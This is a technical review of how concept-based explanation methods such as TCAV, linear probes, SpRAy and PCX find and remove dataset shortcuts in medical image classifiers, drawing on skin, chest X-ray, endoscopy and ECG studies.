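# Limits of concept-based explanations for finding and removing dataset bias in medical deep learning models

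## Shortcuts in medical classifiers and the methods that describe them as concepts

A deep learning classifier for medical images is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign a diagnosis to a picture. It learns whatever features separate the labels in those examples, including some that have nothing to do with disease. Dataset bias is a pattern in data collection that links a medically irrelevant feature, such as a ruler beside a mole, to a label. Such a feature is called an artifact, and a classifier that relies on it instead of medical evidence has learned a shortcut. Concept-based explanation methods represent the artifact as a concept, a feature that a person can name, within the numbers the classifier computes. Researchers use this representation to find and remove shortcuts.

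A well-known case comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) public archive of dermoscopy images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 images of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones. Coloured elliptical patches lay beside the lesion in 8,973 of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. Most papers call the patches band-aids, but Nauta and colleagues identify them as colour calibration charts.

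They trained a VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, on four fifths of these images and then edited images from the remaining fifth. When they pasted a patch beside the lesion in 361 malignant images, the classifier's sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions it flags) fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Filling the same area with artificial skin produced no comparable drop, so the patch itself was responsible. Removing patches had a smaller effect. When they painted over the patches in benign images, specificity (the share of benign lesions it classifies as benign) fell from 0.999 to 0.788. The classifier still recognised most of these lesions as benign without the patches, which makes the shortcut harder to notice but no less dangerous when a patch lies next to a malignant lesion.

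An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because developers usually hold back a random part of their collection for testing, and that part contains the same regularities as the rest. In the ISIC images, the rule "patch, therefore benign" is correct every time it applies, and it applies to about 41% of the archive, in the test images as much as in the training images, so following it raises the score. Nauta and colleagues measured a specificity of 0.750 on their full test set and 0.537 when they left out the images with patches. The shortcut does not explain the whole gap, because the patch images still scored 0.788 after the patches were removed. These images probably show lesions that are easier to classify as benign, as Nauta and colleagues suspect. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports a smaller gap for the same type of network trained on the same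 archive. Its classifier ranked a random malignant image above a random benign one 93% of the time on all test images and 87% of the time on those without patches.

Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, tested an extreme case of the same problem in microscope images of tissue. In each 200 by 200 pixel cancer image, they replaced a 5 by 5 pixel square in the corner with a single colour close to that of the stained tissue. In some images the change was hardly visible. A classifier trained on the altered dataset reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same flaw, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. Heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed to the classifier's answer, indicated that it was responding to the square.

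Testing can expose a shortcut only if the test data breaks the correlation between the artifact and the label. A common design compares a model's results on a clean test set, which lacks the artifact, with its results on a biased test set, in which researchers insert the artifact into images of every class. Researchers must already know about the artifact to insert it, and explanation methods are largely meant to help them discover such artifacts.

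### Concepts as directions inside a network

A relevance heatmap scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the output, so a bright band-aid suggests that the classifier used the band-aid in that image. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed explanations based on concepts because a heatmap covers only one image and doesn't let the user choose which feature to examine. In their experiment, 50 people used heatmaps to judge whether a network relied more on the object in a picture or on its caption. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

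The concept methods work on the intermediate results of a neural network, which processes an image in layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the pixel values, each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer gives a score for each possible diagnosis. The list that a layer computes for an image is the image's activation at that layer. A list of *m* numbers specifies a point in *m*-dimensional space, much as two coordinates specify a point on a map, so every image in a dataset has a point in the same space.

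A concept can then correspond to a direction. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and a ruler in the picture typically raised the first by 3 and the second by 1. The direction (3, 1) would represent "ruler" in that layer, and an image's position along it would indicate how strongly the layer had responded to ruler-like content. Real layers have far more numbers, and a single number seldom matches a single concept, because several may respond to the same thing and one may respond to several unrelated things. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) therefore works mostly with directions rather than individual numbers.

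Researchers usually find such a direction with a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what each layer contributes. A probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results, and predicts that the concept is present if the sum passes a threshold. The network itself is unchanged. If the probe does well on images it was not trained on, the layer contains information about the concept that a weighted sum can extract. Which layers contain such information depends on the concept. Kim and colleagues could separate colours at every depth of a network, but they separated objects and people better in the higher layers.

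Kim and colleagues also used the probe to describe the concept. An analyst gathers some images with the concept and some without, records the network's activations for them at one layer, and fits the probe, a linear classifier, to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the classifier's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups and points toward the side with the concept. A boundary that separates the groups well can still give an inaccurate direction. The concept does not have to be a label the network was built to predict, and in one of their tests 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough.

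### The TCAV score

A CAV provides a direction, and the next thing to establish is whether the diagnosis depends on it. Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, does this by moving an image's activation a tiny distance along the CAV and checking whether the score for a given class goes up. Write $a(x)$ for the activation of image $x$, $v$ for the CAV, and $h$ for the remaining layers, which turn an activation into the score for that class. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

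$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $\nabla h$ lists how fast the class score changes with each number in the activation, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In the two-number example, suppose an image's melanoma score rises by 0.2 per unit of the first number and falls by 0.1 per unit of the second. Then $S(x) = 0.2 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.5$. Kim and colleagues first scale the CAV to length 1, which doesn't change the sign. The result is positive, so more "ruler" means a higher melanoma score for this image.

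The TCAV score is the share of images for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images in } X \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in } X}$$

Kim and colleagues define $X$ as the set of all images of the class, while Pahde and colleagues use the images that contain the artifact. A score near 1 means that the concept raises the class score for almost every image in $X$, a score near 0 means that it lowers the class score for almost every image, and 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. Pahde and colleagues therefore report the distance from 0.5. The score does not depend on the size of the effect on each image, which matters when the score is used to prove that a correction worked.

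Any two sets of images will yield a CAV, even two random ones, so the direction it gives may be meaningless. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images, and keep the concept only if its scores differ from 0.5 by a statistically significant amount. They tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from level 0 to level 4. For the mild level 1, the TCAV score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level. The network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to give the aneurysms less weight. The hope behind the approach is that an expert will recognise when a named concept is wrong and can then act on it.

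### Four steps, from finding a shortcut to checking its removal

TCAV tests only concepts that someone has thought to test. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to all methods that start from a list of concepts in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. The title refers to a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Nobody could tell this from the horse's answers alone, just as nobody can detect an unsuspected shortcut from a classifier's predictions alone. They propose automatically searching large numbers of heatmaps before the concept stage and leaving the final judgment on each suspicious pattern to a person.

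Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, arranged these activities into a cycle of four steps:

1. **Reveal.** Search the network's heatmaps or internal features for unusual patterns, and have people judge which of them are artifacts.
2. **Model.** Label the images that contain the artifact, fit a CAV to them, and use it to mark where in each image the artifact lies.
3. **Revise.** Change the network so that it depends less on the artifact, either through further training with a penalty or by suppressing the artifact's direction in the activations.
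4. **Re-evaluate.** Measure accuracy on images with the artifact inserted, and measure how much relevance the artifact still attracts. If another shortcut remains, start again.

Each of these steps can fail, and an early error carries into later steps. A shortcut that dominates a class may not look unusual, so the search misses it. The fitted direction may capture valid medical features along with the artifact, a problem called entanglement, and suppressing that direction then also harms the diagnosis. The region that the network responds to may also differ from the one a person would outline. Pahde and colleagues (2025) acknowledge all of these difficulties in their extended version of the framework and add that every step still needs expert supervision.

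### Four datasets with known shortcuts

Shortcuts also occur outside skin images. Pahde and colleagues cite pneumonia classifiers that had learned to recognise which hospital system a chest radiograph came from, because the disease was more common in some hospitals than in others. Researchers rarely know for certain how far a network relies on a natural artifact, so the 2025 paper combines natural artifacts with controlled ones, inserted into a fixed share of the images or recordings of exactly one class.

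| Dataset | Task | Natural artifacts | Controlled artifact and insertion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (25,331 skin images) | Eight types of lesion | Band-aid, ruler, skin marker, reflection | Black circle, as from a microscope, in 20% of melanoma images |
| HyperKvasir (10,662 images of the digestive tract) | Disease or no disease | Insertion tube, mainly without disease | Timestamp in 10% of disease images |
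| CheXpert (28,878 chest radiographs) | Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or not | Pacemaker, mainly with cardiomegaly | Raised brightness in 10% of cardiomegaly images |
| PTB-XL (21,837 heart recordings) | 23 heart conditions | None studied | Constant high signal in 50% of recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy |

The artifacts differ in extent and medical meaning, and both matter for the methods. A timestamp sits in one place and has an outline, while a brightness shift covers the whole radiograph, so no mask can separate it from the heart. PTB-XL contains electrocardiograms (ECGs), ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity through twelve channels. Its artifact fills the first second of one channel. Unlike the other artifacts, a pacemaker has medical meaning, but it is not what makes a heart enlarged.

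Pahde and colleagues trained several kinds of network on these data. Without any correction, the controlled artifacts reduced the accuracy of their ResNet50, a widely used image network with fifty layers, from 0.87 on the clean test set to 0.28 on the biased one for ISIC2019, from 0.97 to 0.62 for HyperKvasir and from 0.81 to 0.44 for CheXpert. Its errors were consistent with the shortcut, as it labelled 85% of the non-melanoma lesions in the biased ISIC2019 images as melanoma, against 2% in the clean ones. The 85% figure comes from the network before a further round of ordinary training, which did not change its accuracy on either ISIC2019 test set. Their other image networks, a VGG16 and a vision transformer, also lost accuracy on all three datasets, and the transformer fell to 0.25 on CheXpert.

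Networks of the same design trained without the inserted artifacts scored 0.88, 0.97 and 0.82 on clean images, so the shortcut lowered clean scores by at most 0.01. A developer comparing the two versions on clean images would have had no reason to prefer either. In HyperKvasir and CheXpert, inserting the artifact into a tenth of one class's images was enough to make the network depend on it.

On the biased test set of heart recordings, the rate of false alarms for left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, rose from 0.00 to 0.43, while accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.94. A drop of about this size would be expected if accuracy is averaged over 23 separate yes-or-no answers and the artifact affects only one of them.

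These figures measure how strongly a network depends on an artifact, not its error rate in practice, because a biased test set puts the artifact into every image and a clinic would not. Artifacts inserted into training data can also have much larger effects than natural ones. In the 2023 experiments of Pahde and colleagues, pasting real band-aids into the skin images lowered the accuracy of a VGG16 from 80.1% to 71.5%, and some of that loss may have come from band-aids that covered part of the lesion. Adding a synthetic line of text, which had also been inserted into training images of one class, lowered a VGG16's accuracy from 86.9% to 19.1%. The two other networks in that study showed the same contrast. But these accuracies are averaged over all lesion types, which can hide a large drop in a single class, as it did in the heart recordings.

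## Finding a shortcut nobody has named

Pahde and colleagues knew in advance about many of the artifacts in their experiments. A developer who trains a classifier on a new collection of images has to find a shortcut before describing or removing it. The developer can search the classifier's behaviour for unusual patterns, or test a long list of named concepts and hope that it includes the shortcut.

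### Unusual behaviour and spurious behaviour

A classifier's behaviour is unusual if it occurs on few images, and spurious if it relies on a feature with no bearing on the diagnosis. Neither implies the other. For example, some melanomas have almost no pigment. A search for outliers would flag a classifier that recognised these by their blood vessels, even though there is a good medical reason to treat them differently from most melanomas.

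The opposite case, a shortcut that looks normal, is more dangerous. The coloured patches in the ISIC images lay beside almost half of the benign lesions, so a classifier that relies on them is not behaving unusually for that class. Pahde and colleagues leave it to medical experts to decide whether an unusual pattern is valid, but the experts would not be shown a shortcut that looks normal, so they could not catch it.

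### Grouping images by the reasons for their classification

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, groups images by which parts of them influenced the classifier. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced it because examining heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset. It works as follows:

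1. Compute a relevance heatmap for every image of one class. If several classes are analysed together, the groups may simply correspond to the classes.
2. Compare all pairs of heatmaps and link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
3. Apply spectral clustering to this web of links. The method writes the links as a matrix and computes its eigenvalues, numbers that reflect how the web is connected. A web made of four separate pieces has four eigenvalues of zero, so a clear jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue suggests four groups.
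4. Plot the images so that similar heatmaps lie close together, and have a person inspect each group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They found that the classifier used four strategies to recognise horses. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two relied on a photographer's source tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

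The tag formed two groups because it appeared in both upright and wide pictures, presumably at different positions in the heatmap. SpRAy can therefore split one shortcut into several groups, and a shortcut whose position varies more may not form a group at all.

Using SpRAy, the researchers also found that a neural network trained on the same photographs was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make each picture square. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had not suspected this shortcut, even after inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

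Anders and colleagues adapted the method to larger datasets. Spectral clustering computes coordinates for each image as an intermediate step, and they project these into two dimensions so that a person can see the groups. They also rank the classes by how cleanly their groups separate, so the person knows which classes to inspect first.

Heatmaps are hard to compare when an artifact appears in different places in different images. A ruler may lie above, below or beside a mole, so two heatmaps that both highlight a ruler can have little in common. Anders and colleagues addressed this by clustering relevance scores from inside the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a common way to compute heatmaps, starts with the output score and divides it among the numbers in the previous layer, then repeats this down to the pixels. Stopping partway gives each neuron, a unit that computes one feature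 of the image, a relevance score at each position. If researchers keep only a neuron's highest score across all positions, they retain how much its feature mattered but not where it was.

Pahde and colleagues examined a melanoma classifier. Images with rulers were scattered throughout the plot based on heatmaps, but they formed a group in the plot based on relevance scores from the third of the network's four main blocks.

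### Grouping neurons and finding prototypes

The relevance scores inside a network form a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. SpRAy compares the rows. Pahde and colleagues also compare the columns, to find neurons that the network uses differently from the rest. If $r_i$ lists the relevance of neuron $i$ for every image, the distance between two neurons is

$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\lVert r_i \rVert \, \lVert r_j \rVert}$$

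Suppose three neurons have relevance scores of (4, 0, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0) for three images. The distance between the first two is 0, because they matter for the same images in the same proportions. The third is at distance 1 from both. A plot of these distances shows which neurons lie apart from the others, and a person looks at the images for which those neurons mattered most. The approach depends on the network having many neurons with overlapping roles, since otherwise every neuron would look like an outlier.

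DORA (Data-Agnostic Representation Analysis) compares neurons without using relevance scores. It generates inputs that strongly activate each neuron and records how the other neurons in the layer respond to them. Neurons that respond to similar inputs end up close together. DORA can also use real images, but it does not need the training images. It does not measure whether the neurons' responses affect the diagnosis.

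For the melanoma class, DORA singled out neurons that responded to rulers and white hairs, and the comparison of relevance scores singled out ones that responded to rulers and a bluish tint. Pahde and colleagues treat the tint as an artifact, but a blue-white veil over a lesion is a recognised sign of melanoma. A dermatologist would have to look at the images to tell whether the neurons were responding to the lesion or to the colour of the photograph.

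Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) can reveal a shortcut without relying on outliers. PCX fits a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that describes data as several clouds of points, to the rows of the table for one class. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, an average profile of which neurons mattered for that group of images. A person sees typical images for each prototype alongside its most relevant neurons. A shortcut used on half of a class can therefore appear as the prototype of a large cloud, even though it would not stand out as an outlier.

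### Where each search failed on medical data

Pahde and colleagues applied these searches to all four of their datasets. The table shows the results for the inserted artifacts and for two natural ones, the insertion tube and the pacemaker. The image and neuron groups are based on relevance scores from inside the networks.

| Artifact and network | Image groups (SpRAy) | Neuron groups | Prototypes (PCX) |
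|---|---|---|---|
| Constant signal in PTB-XL, XResNet50 | Group found, but not an outlier | Outlier | Found |
| Insertion tube in HyperKvasir, VGG16 | Group found, but not an outlier | Group found, but not an outlier | Found |
| Timestamp in HyperKvasir, ResNet50 | Outlier | Group found | Found |
| Timestamp in HyperKvasir, vision transformer | Not reported | Not reported | Not found |
| Pacemaker in CheXpert, VGG16 | Outlier | Outlier | No clear prototype |
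| Brightness in CheXpert, VGG16 | Outlier | Not found | Found |
| Brightness in CheXpert, vision transformer | Group found | Not found | Found |
| Black circle in ISIC2019, ResNet50 | Outlier | Outlier | Found |

A dominant shortcut can look normal, as it did in the heart recordings. The recordings with the inserted signal formed a coherent group, but the group made up half of the class and was too large to be an outlier. The neurons that responded to the signal did stand apart, probably because there were few of them. PCX also found the shortcut, with a prototype that covered 50% of the test recordings in the class, the same share that the researchers had given the signal.

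For the brightness shift, SpRAy separated the brightened radiographs clearly, but no group of neurons stood out. Pahde and colleagues then looked at the neurons that PCX had linked to the brightened images and found the example images for those neurons hard to interpret. It is much harder to notice that several images are all slightly too bright than that they all contain a ruler.

PCX did not clearly isolate pacemakers, which appeared in several prototypes but did not form one of their own. One neuron that seemed to respond to pacemakers and similar objects was highly relevant to most of the prototypes, so the artifact was visible in the neurons but did not define a separate strategy. SpRAy and the comparison of neurons, by contrast, both found the artifact as an outlier.

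The most worrying result is for the vision transformer on HyperKvasir. Its prototypes differed in clinically valid features, and none focused on the timestamp. Yet the model's accuracy fell from 0.93 on the clean test set to 0.42 when every image had a timestamp. Anyone who relied on the prototypes would have concluded that the model was using medical evidence. Pahde and colleagues report no other search for artifacts in this model. They conclude that they detected every artifact they considered, but this is true of the timestamp only because they found it in a different network.

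They also had an easier task than a developer would, because they knew what to look for in each plot. They don't report how many of the unusual groups turned out to be medically valid. The results show that the plots contained the information, but not how often someone who didn't know what to look for would recognise it, or how much time they would spend on false alarms.

Delzer and Bender (2026) reported less encouraging results from an independent test in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They labelled images for several correction methods with SpRAy instead of using labels known to be correct. They deliberately chose small datasets in which the artifact and the class almost always occurred together. SpRAy struggled with this severe imbalance and with complex features. They knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling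 by hand.

### Testing a list of named concepts

When a method uses a list of concepts, every result comes with a name, so there are no unnamed groups to interpret. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) uses such a list to explain individual errors. Its method looks for a small change in the concepts that would have led the classifier to the right answer.

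They first fit a CAV for each concept on the list. For a misclassified image, they then search for weights $w_i$ that minimise

$$L\Big(y,\ h\big(a(x) + \sum_i w_i c_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert w \rVert_2$$

As before, $a(x)$ is the image's activation, but $h$ now gives the scores for all classes. Each $c_i$ is a CAV, scaled so that a weight of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept seen in the training examples. The loss $L$ is small when the correct class $y$ gets a high probability. The other two terms penalise large weights and push most of them to zero, so the explanation contains only a few concepts. The method also limits the weights so that it cannot add a concept already present in the image or remove one that is absent. A large negative weight on "blur" means that less blur would have helped the model predict the correct class.

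Abid and colleagues first tested this on animal photographs, where they could control the shortcut. They trained 20 networks, each on data in which one animal always appeared with a particular object or background, such as dogs with snow. They then showed each network images of that animal without that object or background. On average, the method ranked the missing object or background among its top three concepts for 95% of the errors, compared with 4% for networks trained without the shortcut. The method also worked in most cases when only about a fifth of the training images contained the shortcut.

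Their first medical test used a network that sorts skin photographs into 114 conditions. They added eight concepts relevant to dermatology, including dark skin, skin hair and several kinds of blur, to a general list of 168. The training data for allergic contact dermatitis had 259 images of the lightest skin types and only 24 of the darkest. The network misclassified 24 test images of the condition on dark skin, and for 23 of them dark skin was among the three concepts with the most negative weights. Heatmaps for two of these images gave no indication that skin colour was involved.

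The result fits the imbalance in the data, but it doesn't prove that skin colour caused the errors. The network was right only 20% of the time overall, so it must have misclassified many images of light skin too. The list also produced irrelevant suggestions, such as "water" and "ashcan". Abid and colleagues think these concepts may resemble skin textures that the list had no name for, and they expect users to discard them. Users would find it harder to recognise an irrelevant suggestion if it were a plausible medical term.

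In the second test, they took a network trained to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and applied it to images from Stanford. The training images all showed the chest from the front or back, while some of the Stanford images showed it from the side. In all 150 misclassified side views they sampled, "lateral view" received the most negative weight of any concept. This correctly identifies how the images differed from the training images, but it is not a shortcut, because the network was not trained on any side views and so could not have learned to associate them with a diagnosis.

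Both tests succeeded with concepts the researchers had thought to include. When Abid and colleagues repeated the animal experiment without the relevant concept on the list, the method returned related ones. Its top five included "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard" when "bed" was missing. When "snow" was missing, the top five were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight", and few people would guess snow from that list. Abid and colleagues did not repeat this test on medical images.

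### Widening the list with text

Collecting example images for each concept is expensive in medicine because an expert often has to label them. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) creates CAVs from written descriptions instead. It uses a vision-language model, which is trained to give an image and a matching description similar vectors, and trains a linear map from those vectors to the activations of the classifier being examined. This map can turn any phrase into a direction in the classifier's activation space, and the method then calculates how the class scores change along that direction.

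To test the method, they took a large collection of chest X-rays and removed every patient who had atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They then trained a network on the remaining data, in which atelectasis always came with a device. They took 5,000 random sentences from radiologists' reports and ranked them by how strongly each one raised the network's score for atelectasis. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 mentioned support devices and only 2 related to atelectasis. For a network trained on the unaltered data, 13 of the top 50 mentioned devices and 28 related to atelectasis.

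This is a good result for a search in which nobody had to choose the concepts by hand. Those 13 sentences are harder to interpret. The ordinary network may rely somewhat on devices, but Nicolson and colleagues say that errors in the linear map or noise in the gradients could also explain the sentences, and they could not tell which was responsible. A developer usually has no unbiased network for comparison, so a weaker shortcut could be hard to distinguish from this noise.

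The method can also test only the concepts that someone writes down. Radiologists routinely mention tubes and pacemakers but have little reason to mention that an image is slightly too bright. A longer list would help, but any list leaves part of the network's representation unexplained, and people can only use so many concepts at once.

### When the shortcut is not on the list

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user does not know what to look for. They used hand X-rays for estimating a child's stage of development, knee X-rays with different grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of each dataset.

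They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. They added the artifact to images that a network had not assigned to the affected class and counted how often its prediction switched to that class. They treated a network as relying on the artifact if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every artifact and class.

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist labelled the bones and joints that doctors examine to judge a child's age, and the researchers computed TCAV scores for these concepts. When they added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV showed that the network relied on it. When they left the artifact out, the scores for the medical concepts did not differ significantly between the normal networks and those with a shortcut. So the scores for other concepts may not reveal a shortcut that nobody tests for. TCAV did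 not reliably detect the blurred background even when it was included as a concept.

TCAV did have one advantage over heatmaps in that it gave fewer false alarms about the tag. Heatmaps often highlighted the tag even in networks that did not use it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before, and only some were warned about possible artifacts. The networks classified dog breeds, so the study did not directly test how doctors would judge a medical system.

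Among people who had not been warned, the median rating for a network with a shortcut was 3 with TCAV and 4 with no explanation. TCAV made people less confident in the network, but not enough to reject it. Among those who had been warned, the median fell to 2 with TCAV and stayed at 3 with heatmaps. TCAV was the only type of explanation that led people to reject the network, and it did so only when they already knew what might be wrong with it.

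An algorithm could in principle supply the missing concepts. ACE cuts images into segments and groups similar ones into candidate concepts, which TCAV can then test. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE's segmentation step on their altered images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur, so in most cases the artifact would never have become a candidate.

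*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to these findings by proposing a measure of how well an explanation method detects unknown shortcuts, designed to compare all types of explanation. Its subtitle, "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations", is a more optimistic version of the earlier paper's title.

The disagreement depends partly on which images the user examines. Adebayo and colleagues represented a user who does not know about the artifact by comparing explanations for images without it. They did not test SpRAy or PCX, which analyse a whole class at once, including the images with the artifact. Such a search can uncover a shortcut nobody suspected, as it did with the aeroplane padding. The closest equivalents in the medical experiments of Pahde and colleagues are the bluish tint and a PCX prototype for benign moles that focused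 on red skin. Pahde and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy depended on either feature, so it is unclear whether these were harmful shortcuts or merely unusual patterns.

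## A concept the network encodes and a concept it uses

A developer who suspects a shortcut needs to find out whether the classifier relies on it, not just whether the classifier contains information about it. A layer encodes a concept if a person can read the concept from the layer's activations. The network uses a concept if changing only that concept would change the prediction. A network for chest X-rays may encode the patient's sex in every layer and still give a man and a woman with equally healthy lungs the same result.

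Many concept methods measure whether a network encodes a concept but present the result as evidence that the network uses it. This produces false positives, concepts that appear important although the prediction does not depend on them. A developer who acts on a false positive may delete harmless information and leave the real shortcut in place.

### Reading race from chest X-rays

Earlier researchers had taken networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, replaced the last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict the patient's race. It did well, and they concluded that such networks were likely to use racial cues in their diagnoses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, repeated the test with additional networks to see whether the conclusion followed.

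The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that the new layer ranks a random patient from a racial group above a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. With the disease network, the AUC was 0.78 for White patients, 0.80 for Asian patients and 0.78 for Black patients. With a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned any link between race and disease, it was 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78. Even an untrained network with random weights gave values from 0.67 to 0.75.

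The X-rays contain information about race, and a network's layers can pass it along without the diagnosis depending on it. Suppose the last hidden layer has two numbers, one that rises with fluid around the lungs and one that differs between racial groups. If the original last layer multiplies the second number by zero, the diagnosis does not depend on it, but a new last layer can still use it to predict race. Glocker and colleagues therefore call success on this test a necessary but not sufficient condition for the network using race in its diagnosis.

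Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the disease network used the information it encoded about race. The main directions along which its activations varied separated patients by disease but showed no obvious pattern for race or sex. A network trained to predict both race and disease had an average AUC for race about 0.17 higher than the disease network's, so the disease network encoded race much less strongly than it could have. But the disease network was worse at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, and some statistical tests linked race to its outputs. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they could not rule it out.

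Research on language models has found the same problem. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that networks encode grammatical and other properties of a text even when their task does not require them. Like Glocker and colleagues, *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) distinguishes between encoding and use, because a network may ignore information that its activations contain, though it cannot use information they lack. A more direct test of use is to remove the property from the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and, according to the summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how important the property was to the task. Removing any direction from the activations may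 do some damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

### A probe can succeed without learning the concept

High probe accuracy does not guarantee that the probe has found the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes* with a ResNet50 trained on everyday photographs. They first trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse". They then collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly labelled as containing a horse, and trained a second probe to recognise those images. None of the second probe's training examples contained a horse.

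On new images, half of which contained the concept, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the second probes 74%, averaged over 148 concepts. The directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). The directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44.

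An ordinary probe can therefore get much of its accuracy from things that tend to accompany the concept. If dermatologists placed rulers mainly beside large moles, a probe for "ruler" could score well by detecting large moles. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that their probes separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts, because a layer has far more numbers than there were examples. Many directions then fit the examples equally well, and the training data alone cannot show which one represents the concept.

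### Why the gradient does not settle the matter

TCAV goes further than a probe because it also uses the gradient of the class score. If the later layers don't use a concept, moving the activations along its direction should not change the score, so TCAV should distinguish concepts the network uses from those it only encodes.

Kim and colleagues trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in captioned pictures, varying how often the caption matched the picture. The TCAV scores closely followed how much each network relied on the captions, as measured by its accuracy on pictures without them. But to build the caption concept, the researchers had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption. Their examples of the word "cab" therefore contained no recognisable cabs, which removed the correlation between word and object that causes problems elsewhere.

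The sensitivity to a concept can be wrong if the probe finds the wrong direction for that concept. Suppose a layer has two numbers, one for the orientation of a bar and one for its colour, and the later layers use only orientation. The gradient of the class score is then (1, 0). The true colour direction is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is correctly $1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 = 0$. Suppose, though, that most of the green bars in the examples are vertical and the colour signal is noisy. A probe for "green" can improve its accuracy by using orientation too, and might find the direction (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then 0.6 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1. A direction of (0.1, 0.995) would also give a score of 1, because TCAV counts only how often the sensitivity is positive.

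Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, ran an experiment of this kind. They trained networks to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones and varied how strongly colour correlated with orientation. Because they generated the images themselves, they could change a bar's colour and leave everything else the same. They define the causal concept effect as

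$$\text{CaCE} = E[f \mid do(C=1)] - E[f \mid do(C=0)]$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, and $do(C=1)$ means setting the concept to "present" in every image instead of selecting the images that already contain it. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network still learned to ignore colour, and its predictions stayed the same when the researchers switched the colours, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. The table shows the other results for the bars.

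| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

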